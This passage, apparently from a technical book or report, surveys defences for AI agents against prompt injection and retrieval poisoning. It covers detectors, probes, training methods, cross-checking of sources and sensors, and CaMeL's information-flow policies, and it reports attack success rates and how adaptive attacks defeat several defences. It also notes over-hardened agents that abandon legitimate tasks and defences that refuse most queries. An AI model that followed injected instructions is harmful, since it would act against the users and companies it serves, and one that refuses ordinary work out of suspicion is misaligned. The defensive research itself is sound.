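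Many successful attacks would also look like ordinary mistakes. An employee affected by EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and a user whose assistant had saved a company's advertising would have received a normal-looking recommendation. If the courier company's cart delivers a parcel to the wrong house, customer service will probably apologise and send another, and the company will record a delivery error unless somebody checks what the agent read before choosing the address.

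## Filtering input and training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can try to stop injected instructions before they change what an agent does, either by inspecting or marking outside text or by training the model not to obey such text. Nearly all of these defences target commands, so a false address or an invented rule can get past them.

### Classifiers and probes

A classifier that scans tool outputs is a separate model, usually much smaller than the agent's. It scores how likely each output is to contain an injected instruction. If the score is above a set threshold, the software around the agent withholds the text, cuts out the suspicious part, warns the agent's model or asks the user. In a post on its browser agent, Anthropic describes classifiers that also look for manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

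How a system handles flagged input affects how useful the agent remains. Suppose a delivery note contains both a request to use the side entrance and a command to change a stranger's address. If the courier company's software withholds the whole note from the agent, the cart goes to the wrong door.

A probe works from the model's internal activity instead of the text. As the agent's model processes a tool output, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. The probe is a small function that developers train on labelled examples to turn this list into a score. A common form is

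score = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Probes take little compute because they reuse the model's own processing of the text, but they may also share its mistakes. If the model represents an injected command as an ordinary step of the task, the probe may have little to detect.

### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

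Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one delivery note in 10,000 is malicious, and that the company's detector catches 95% of malicious notes and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If b is the share of malicious notes, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest notes it flags, then

P(malicious | flagged) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%

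In 10,000 notes, the company can expect 0.95 true alarms and 99.99 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. An employee who reviews every flagged note will probably soon start approving them without reading them.

Catching more attacks would barely improve the ratio of false alarms to true ones, because even a detector that caught every attack would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. To get down to one false alarm per true alarm, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. It could lower the rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

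The same detector looks excellent on a test set where half of the notes are malicious, because it raises 95 true alarms there for each false one. Developers therefore need to publish the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic as well as the detection rate.

An attacker can also exploit a 5% miss rate by trying many different texts. If each of 20 texts has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Resending the same text would normally not help, because the detector would give it the same score each time.

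### Anthropic's results with and without probes

Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. The probes check what a tool returns before the model uses it and flag anything that resembles a hidden command. The table combines results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. All the models ran with thinking turned on. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in browsing.

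| Setting | Model | Success rate per attempt, without → with defence | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker (July) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker (July) | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker (September) | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker (September) | Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 40 → 39 of 40 |
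| Coding, stronger attacker (September) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |
| Computer use (July) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use (September) | Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6 → 5 of 14 |
| Browsing, auto mode (July) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browsing, auto mode (July) | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
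| Browsing, auto mode (September) | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% → 0.09% | 18 → 1 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut Opus 5's attack success rate by 80% but Sonnet 5's by only 19%. If they had stopped the same share of attacks on both models, Sonnet 5's rate would have fallen to about 4% instead of 15.76%. This may be because the few attacks that deceive Sonnet 5 look less like commands, so the probes miss them too. The probes may also work better on some models than on others, and the older Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5. Whatever the reason, a developer can't estimate the protection from two layers by multiplying their separate failure rates.

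The scenario counts are less encouraging than the rates per attempt. With the probes on, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every coding scenario.

In computer use, the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by only about a quarter, perhaps because much of the hostile text arrives inside screenshots. The attack success rate fell more sharply for Sonnet 5 without thinking, from 4.86% to 1.04%. So few attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that the test could hardly measure an effect.

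The browsing results are by far the best, but they reflect both the probes and auto mode, which also checks the agent's tool calls. Anthropic gives no browsing figures for the probes alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Opus 5's zero rate in the browser holds only with auto mode on.

Neither card's section on prompt injection gives a false-alarm rate for the probes or compares how many legitimate tasks the agent completes with and without them. Anthropic may well have measured both, but without the figures a customer can't tell how much the probes interfere with legitimate work.

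### Marking outside text as data

The simplest version of spotlighting puts a marker at the start and end of each piece of outside text. Another version inserts a special character between all the words, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the text. The developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells the model not to follow commands in the marked text. The method needs no training, and the agent can still read the whole delivery note.

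This defense works only if the model pays attention to the marks. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence a model more than its tags do, so an attacker who imitates the right style may still succeed.

The markers can also disrupt legitimate tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DEFENSE COMPOSER* that added markers could corrupt file identifiers that an agent needed for its next tool call. Markers could also trigger a second defence that cleans suspicious text, causing it to remove content from harmless results.

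### Training a model to rank its sources

Training can make a model more likely to treat outside text as data. In instruction-hierarchy training, developers give the model conversations in which text from a lower-ranked source conflicts with instructions from a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. If a tool output contains an unrelated command, the right answer is the one the model would have given without the command.

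The ranking doesn't settle every case. The cart should still follow a delivery note about the side entrance, even though the note ranks below the user's request.

SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. Each example contains an input x, made up of a user's request and a document with an injected command. It also contains a good answer y⁺, which does what the user asked, and a bad answer y⁻, which obeys the injected command. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the original model. In the standard method for this, the quantity to minimise is

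loss = −log σ( β · [ log (P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log (P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the original model, and β controls how much differences between the two count. Before training, P and P₀ are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and cuts that of the bad one to a tenth, then with β = 1, σ gives 20/21 and the loss falls to 0.05.

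In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) write that instruction-hierarchy training and SecAlign both resist static attacks notably well. They argue that a thorough test needs stronger attacks, so they built RL-Hammer, a program that learns to write them.

Some injections are hard to learn from because they change the user's own task instead of adding a new one. *SecPO* (2026) describes an agent that had to diagnose a patient. A tool's description contained an injected instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained with a version of SecAlign, followed the instruction. The model trained with SecPO, a newer method, gave the correct diagnosis. This is one of a handful of paired examples, so it doesn't show how often either model fails.

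### Training on attacks from another model

Developers can also have one model write attacks and train another to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated red teaming to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent. A later OpenAI system, GPT-Red, learns through self-play. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI rewards GPT-Red when its text makes a defending model violate higher-priority instructions, then uses the successful attacks to train the defender.

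OpenAI reports mostly good results for the resulting GPT-5.6 models. One technique, which imitates a model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct attacks, sent as user messages, worked on Sol about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which matter more for agents, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol and slightly lower against the two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna.

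GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

The improvement was much smaller on attacks written by people. In July, Anthropic reported that on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 20.8% chance against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The comparison comes from a competitor and covers only one benchmark, but it is what one would expect if Sol had learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those written by people.

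### Thousands of copies of the same attack

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, notes that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern. A large collection of attacks can therefore lack variety.

A November 2026 study by a team from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden and the universities of Waterloo and Zhejiang measured how this affects training (reported in Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Help Net Security). The researchers ran two attack programs against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and trained a separate copy of the model on each program's successful attacks. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies and compared the worst results.

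| Attack program | Practice tasks it broke | Successful attacks collected | Worst hijacking rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40 tasks) |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The same happened in three of the four setups that the researchers tried.

The researchers attribute this to the programs reusing a trick on task after task once they find one that works. Both programs enforce variety by checking for differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early on, so most of the later examples taught the model little.

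The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two collections came from different programs and may differ in more than size and variety. With only 40 test tasks, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 against 11 in very roughly one comparison in ten. The researchers also chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates describe cases already known to be vulnerable. The result shows that a larger collection gave less protection than a smaller one, but not that training made the model worse than no training.

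Another experiment comes closer to showing that training on similar attacks can make a model more vulnerable. *AutoPI* cites a study in which developers added machine-written attacks to the training data, nearly all of them variations on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Google DeepMind's approach fits this evidence, since it rewards its attacking model for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings.

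The researchers in the November study built a similar remedy called PIPETTE. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking program an extra reward for using a new one. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Zorz explains that agents hardened in the usual way can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's task along with the attack.

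On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of legitimate tasks with no attack present, up from 61.86%. If the test used AgentDojo's original 97 tasks, the difference is three tasks, which is too small to count as an improvement but gives no sign that training reduced performance.

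### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Researchers usually test a new defence on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues instead revised the attacks to suit each of the 12 published defences they tested. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its own safety rules. Most had low reported attack success rates, but most failed against the adapted attacks. An attacker can study a finished defence and look for attacks that its designers did not anticipate.

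This result is from 2025, and newer training and layered defences have since lowered the rates. Without any probes, the older coding attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. With auto mode, the number of browser scenarios in which attacks succeeded fell from 81 of 129 against Opus 4.8 to one.

The tests show real gains, but only against the attackers they used. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker still succeeded in most attempts against Opus 5. This suggests that attacks now take more skill and preparation, which protects users from casual attackers but not necessarily from well-prepared ones.

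Layered defences can also interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues tested combinations of 13 defences on AgentDojo with the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each combination 40 times without an attack and 240 times with one.

| Defences | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Average time per task, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 15 s |
| Boundary markers, limited choice of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 s |
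| Spotlighting, one text cleaner | 57.5% | 2.9% | 546 s |
| Action checker, one text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 935 s |
| Spotlighting, two text cleaners, action checker | 5.0% | 0.0% | 11 s |

With four defences in place, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of its 38 failures to interactions between the defences. For example, a text cleaner might remove the evidence that the action checker needed to approve a legitimate call. Repairing how the defences passed information to one another raised task completion from 5% to 35% without letting any attack succeed, but the undefended agent still completed far more tasks.

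They then wrote attacks knowing every defence in each combination. The success rate rose to 8.0% both for the four defences and for the pair that used boundary markers and limited the agent's choice of tools. The agent with four defences was therefore no safer against these attacks than the one with two, and it could do hardly any of its work.

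## Checking documents and sensors against one another

Defences that look for commands miss false facts, but an agent may still catch these by comparing its sources. If one page says that couriers may leave medicine at the door and four say that the customer must sign, that one page is probably wrong. A self-driving car can likewise treat an obstacle as suspect if its LiDAR detects it but its camera doesn't.

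Cross-checking works only if the sources fail independently. Suppose three sources each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of cases, so a majority vote errs about a seventh as often as one source. If all three copied the same page, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, as often as one source. Attackers also choose which sources to corrupt, so security depends on how many separate things they would have to corrupt.

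### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary retrieval system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one poisoned passage can change how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. Software then combines the answers.

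For multiple-choice questions, the software simply counts votes. Let m be the number of poisoned passages. Among the honest passages, let v₁ be the votes for the leading answer and v₂ the votes for the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

v₁ − v₂ > m

The attacker can at most give all m votes to the runner-up, which isn't enough to overtake the leader. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

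Suppose the delivery agent retrieves ten passages to find out whether it may leave a box of medicine at the door. The right answer is no, and three poisoned passages say yes. The result depends on the other seven:

| Honest passages saying no | Honest passages saying yes | Honest passages silent | Final vote, no to yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 to 3 | Right |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Right |
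| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 to 3 | Tie |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 to 3 | Wrong |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 to 5 | Wrong |

A silent passage doesn't settle the question, such as a page on depot opening hours. In the last row, two honest passages come from an outdated leaflet that allowed doorstep delivery. Poisoned passages are a minority of the ten in every row, but the attacker still wins in two of them. The guarantee protects only the answer that most honest passages support, so it doesn't help if outdated passages outnumber current ones.

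Votes are harder to count when the model answers in its own words, because "a signature is required" and "the customer must sign" mean the same thing but don't match word for word. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final reply from the common ones without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next token. No probability can exceed 1, so any one passage has limited influence.

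Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on two small models, with one poisoned passage among ten. On short-answer questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded in 37% to 80% of trials without the defence and 3% to 15% with it. Under this attack, 51% to 72% of answers were correct, but the researchers could prove that an answer would stay correct under any attack for only 26% to 38% of questions. A better attack might succeed on some of the rest. For multiple-choice questions, the proven share was about 70%. In a further short-answer test, the proven share fell to zero once five of the ten passages were poisoned.

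### The cost of keeping passages apart

Some questions can be answered only by combining several passages. One page might list the controlled medicines and another might say that controlled medicines require a signature. A model that sees only one of these pages can't tell whether a particular box needs a signature, so it gives no answer for either page and the right answer gets no votes.

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran RobustRAG's keyword version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. With no attack, it reduced accuracy to 54% on all three models, from between 71% and 82% without it. The need to combine passages probably isn't the only cause, because GPT-4o also lost 31 percentage points on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. Xiang and colleagues had found much smaller losses with other models, and they leave questions that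 need several passages to future work.

In one test, putting the passages in groups of three removed a loss of 7 percentage points. But ten passages then form only four groups, so three poisoned passages in different groups would corrupt three of the four answers.

Generating a separate answer from each passage also takes longer. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the normal response time, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. The software can process the passages in parallel, so much of the gap between the two results may come from how each team ran the model.

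### When agreement is suspicious

An attacker who plants several passages for one question often has the same language model write them all, so they tend to resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues' defence, TrustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and discards a cluster whose members are too alike. It also compares the passages' wording to avoid discarding a clean passage grouped with a single poisoned one.

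In a second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It drops passages that conflict with the rest and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

The table shows attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The search returned five passages.

| Poisoned passages added per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
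|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Voting works best when only one passage is poisoned, and clustering when several are. With one of the embedding models, TrustRAG's clustering stage had an F1 score between 90 and 98 out of 100 when two or more passages were poisoned, but only 3 when one was. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned passages that a filter finds with the share of its removals that are correct. When no passages were poisoned, the clustering stage still removed 12% to 33% of them, depending on the question set. TrustRAG roughly doubled the response time.

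When only one passage is poisoned, most of the protection comes from what the model learned in training. This works well on these question sets because Llama could answer 70% of the Natural Questions set without any documents. It would help much less with a courier company's own rules, because the model did not learn them in training and so has nothing to compare with the passages.

#### Tracing the words behind an answer

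TRACE, a detector that Chen and colleagues developed, looks for words that push the model towards the same answer in passage after passage. For each token i in a passage, it calculates

influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | passage)‖

Here y is a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", and ∇ᵢ measures how much the probability of that opening would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. TRACE collects the most influential words or phrases in each passage and keeps as candidates those that occur in enough passages. It then repeats the calculation with each candidate in place of y. If words from a candidate are again influential in enough passages, TRACE raises an alarm before the model answers. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't run it.

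When all five passages were poisoned, a balanced setting detected 88% of attacks. It raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. A more sensitive setting detected over 95% of attacks on three of the models. It took about one second per question on two of them and nine seconds on the third. It often also identified the attacker's intended false answer, which an investigator can then search for.

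The results were much worse outside these conditions. When one of five passages was poisoned, the balanced setting detected only 10% of attacks, about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean searches, so an alarm would give the company almost no evidence of an attack. With ten passages, five of them poisoned, it detected 99% of attacks but raised false alarms on 58% of clean searches. With twenty passages, the false-alarm rate was 85% and each check took 50 seconds. Unpoisoned passages are more likely to share a word in longer lists, and the fixed thresholds don't adjust for list length.

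Because attacks are rare, even a 13% false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen, with a further check on whatever it flags.

RobustRAG treats agreement between passages as a sign of truth, while TRACE and TrustRAG's clustering treat some kinds of agreement as a sign of an attack. Both interpretations can be right. Five passages may match because the fact is well known or because one person wrote them all, and their agreement alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

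### Retests in 2026

Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG on the same retrieved passages. With one poisoned passage per question, TrustRAG reduced the number of replies endorsing the false answer from 35 to 11 out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions, as judged by a language model. RobustRAG's keyword vote reduced the Natural Questions count to 20. On HotpotQA, counting any mention of the false answer, the keyword vote removed it from 15 replies but introduced it into 15 others.

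A defence can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them. Among the HotpotQA replies that Dahal and Xiong checked by hand, TrustRAG had prevented 16 real errors and caused 6. Compared with no defence, simply telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence increased endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

They also tested detectors that use the passages' search scores. With one poisoned passage, such a detector stopped 59 of 60 replies containing the false answer, but with five it stopped none. This is the opposite of TRACE's pattern. A single poisoned passage can stand out from clean ones, but not when every passage is poisoned.

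A defence can also lower the attack success rate by refusing to answer. In the tests on British building regulations, one defence was a checker that compared each sentence of an answer with the evidence it cited. Every combination of defences that included this checker refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the system withheld answers when the checker couldn't confirm a claim. The checker never identified a contradiction, so a company that saw only the low attack success rate would wrongly think that it had recognised the poison.

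*ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a method that filters the retrieved documents, drafts several candidate answers, and searches for more evidence on each before choosing a final answer. The paper reports competitive results against single and mixed attacks, including some that take the filter into account. It leaves attacks that also poison the follow-up searches to future work, so it doesn't test whether the extra evidence is independent when an attacker targets those searches too.

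Adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had seemed to work, as they do with defences against injected instructions, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems. Many filters also assume that poisoned text looks unusual, but Xu and colleagues point out that newer poisoned text is fluent and fits in with the rest of the collection. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on poisoned passages with varied style and reasoning, and the attack success rate stayed below 10%, but these attacks were not tailored to both of TrustRAG's stages.

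### Comparing a camera, a LiDAR and a radar

A car's sensors measure different things, so they should often make different mistakes. A camera records colour and texture but works poorly in the dark. LiDAR measures distances precisely. Radar uses radio waves, so it works in fog and rain. It also directly measures how fast an object is approaching, but its picture is much coarser.

Combining their data is called sensor fusion, and Khan and colleagues describe two main ways of doing it. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data, for example by attaching the colours in the camera image to the matching LiDAR points, and one detector examines the result. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the boxes they draw. It projects the LiDAR's box onto the camera image and treats the two as the same object if

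(area the boxes share) / (total area they cover) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. If the LiDAR reports a van and no camera box matches it, the software can reject the van as noise.

How much this protects the car depends on the rule for disagreements. In an invented example, each sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of scans, independently of the others:

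| Rule for braking | Real obstacles missed | Scans with false braking | If an attacker adds an object to one sensor | If an attacker hides an object from one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.25% | 2% | Car brakes | Car still brakes |
| Both of two sensors report it | 9.75% | 0.01% | Car ignores it | Car fails to brake |
| Two of three sensors report it | 0.7% | 0.03% | Car ignores it | Car still brakes |

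The last two columns assume that the other sensors work correctly. With two sensors, the developer has to choose between unnecessary braking and missed obstacles. A third sensor makes a majority possible, but only if it can detect the object. If the radar's picture is too coarse to show a pedestrian, the radar adds no vote, just as a silent passage adds none, and the car again needs the other two sensors to agree.

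Real systems usually weigh confidence scores instead of counting votes, and early fusion produces no separate results for each sensor to compare. As the *ATLAS* tests showed, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data can still accept false vehicles. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found a major gap in them, the lack of defences that check whether the sensors are consistent. The studies therefore give no detection rates or response times for such checks to compare with those for TrustRAG and TRACE.

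### Checks over time, against physics and against maps

Tracking already filters out many brief errors by comparing each reading with earlier ones, but waiting for confirmation delays the reaction to real objects. If the software makes ten scans a second and accepts an object only after five scans in a row, it needs about half a second. A car at 60 km/h travels 8 metres in that time. The delay matters much less for the delivery cart, which would move only 70 centimetres at 5 km/h.

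Other checks use simple physics. An object that appears to move 10 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart would have to be travelling at 360 km/h, so it is probably an error or two different objects. A solid van should block the LiDAR's view of whatever is behind it. If the LiDAR's boxes show a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h but the radar measures no movement, at least one of them is wrong.

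The software can check satellite positions in a similar way. It can estimate where the cart should be from motion sensors that track its acceleration and direction. If the cart was moving at 2 metres a second and the satellite receiver places it 15 metres further on a second later, the software can give the satellite position less weight. But the motion sensors' errors build up over time, so the cart can't rely on them indefinitely. A satellite error that grows slowly is also harder to notice than a jump.

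A map can help a cart check its sensor readings against permanent features. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the cart can stop even if its camera misses the sign, and it can treat a wall detected in the middle of a mapped road as suspect. But roadworks, parked vans and pedestrians aren't on the map, so the cart can't dismiss an obstacle just because the map doesn't show it. These checks usually show that something is wrong without showing which source is at fault, and the safe response is often to slow down. Someone who can trigger the check may therefore be able to delay the cart even if it never accepts the false input.

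### When the sources are not independent

RobustRAG's guarantee is based on the number of poisoned passages, but an attacker may be able to poison several passages by corrupting one source. Suppose six of the ten passages about delivering medicines come from websites that copied the same supplier's leaflet. An attacker who changed the leaflet before the websites copied it would gain six votes. One long poisoned document can also supply several votes if the software splits it into passages and the search returns more than one of them. Removing exact duplicates helps only a little, because websites often reword what they copy. The company would have to count votes by original source, but the text of a web page may not show where its claims came from.

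Asking several models doesn't help if they all read the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines a filter for new documents, a step that reranks search results by trust, and a vote among language models from three companies. On Natural Questions, it lowered the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. But when the researchers revised the attack to get past the filter, it succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the revised attack succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it.

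Once the filter had failed, the remaining layers failed together because they relied on the same poisoned evidence. Agreement among the three models reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time, so a user who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have been most confident when the answers were wrong. Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that the reranking and the vote would recover the right answer as long as less than half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, but the measured limits in three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. They conclude that model runs become independent when each reads a separate passage, as in RobustRAG, and that using models from different companies doesn't make them independent.

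Sensors can fail together without an attack. Thick fog can affect both the camera and the LiDAR, and a calibration error can make the software match the wrong boxes. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) showed in simulation that a coordinated attack can deceive two sensors. Fusion makes an attack harder because the attacker must cause consistent errors in more than one sensor, but agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object is there.

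## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Filters, training and cross-checks make it less likely that false input deceives an agent, but they don't always work, so developers can also try to stop a deceived agent's actions before they do harm. In the earlier example, customers' commands changed an address in 18% of runs because the company's check missed 40% of the attempts. If the check missed only 1%, the rate would fall to about 0.5% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01), even though the model would be just as easy to deceive.

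A fixed rule in ordinary software can be more dependable than a detector, because rewording a poisoned document doesn't change the rule's result. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in software security, since attackers will look for the other 1%. Fixed rules also make an agent less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

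### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The system builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. A planner decides which tools to use but never sees outside text, while a reader processes outside text but has no tools.

In Willison's original design, an injected instruction could not add an action, but it could make the reader return a false address, and the next step of the plan would then send the file there. CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each value came from. It handles a request in four steps:

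1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. It has seen only the request and the descriptions of the tools, so outside text can't add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. If a step needs something from outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which returns a value of a set type, such as an email address. The planner never sees this value.
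3. The interpreter keeps a record for each value, listing its sources and who may read it. A value derived from others keeps the link to their sources.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the values and their records, and allows or refuses the call. After a refusal, the software can ask the user.

### A file for a colleague

Suppose a dispatcher asks the courier company's agent to send Tuesday's route plan to Amir, whose email address is in the depot's handover note. The planner writes four steps:

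| Step | Where the result comes from | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the handover note | A note that anyone at the depot can edit | Always allowed |
| Have the reader extract Amir's address | The same note | Always allowed |
| Fetch the route plan | Company files that depot staff may read | Always allowed |
| Email the route plan to the address | No new data | Allowed only if the recipient meets the rule below |

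The rule for the last step might be

recipient ∈ Readers(file) or Sources(recipient) ⊆ {user's request, staff directory}

The recipient must either be allowed to read the file or have an address taken only from the dispatcher's request or the staff directory.

Now suppose an outsider has tampered with the note. If they added a command to send out the payroll file too, it has no effect, because the planner never reads the note, the reader has no tools and the plan has no such step. If they replaced Amir's address with their own, the first three steps run normally, but the policy stops the fourth because the address came from the note and the outsider isn't allowed to read the file being sent. The software then shows the dispatcher the address and asks whether to send the file.

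The policy doesn't detect that the address is false. It would also stop the email if Amir had written down his own private address. If the attacker had used the address of another employee who is allowed to read route plans, the policy would let the file go to the wrong colleague.

CaMeL checks the recipient only when it is about to send the email, so a rejection can waste a lot of work in a long plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. Its software maps every path through the plan and labels each value by its origin. It could detect that the recipient depends on an editable note, reject the plan and return the reason to the planner. The planner might then look Amir up in the staff directory instead.

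This check can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as a rule that the agent must not finish until it has closed every incident ticket it opened. The check may reject some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times. Rules that depend on the actual address still can't be checked until the plan runs.

### How many tasks an agent completes with CaMeL

The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. The revised version of June 2025 reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

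Other teams have measured much larger losses. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, CaMeL lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 32 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 16 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

The result depends heavily on the planner, which has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's tools lack these descriptions by default. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added them to every tool, as CaMeL's designers had done. A test without them would understate how well CaMeL can perform.

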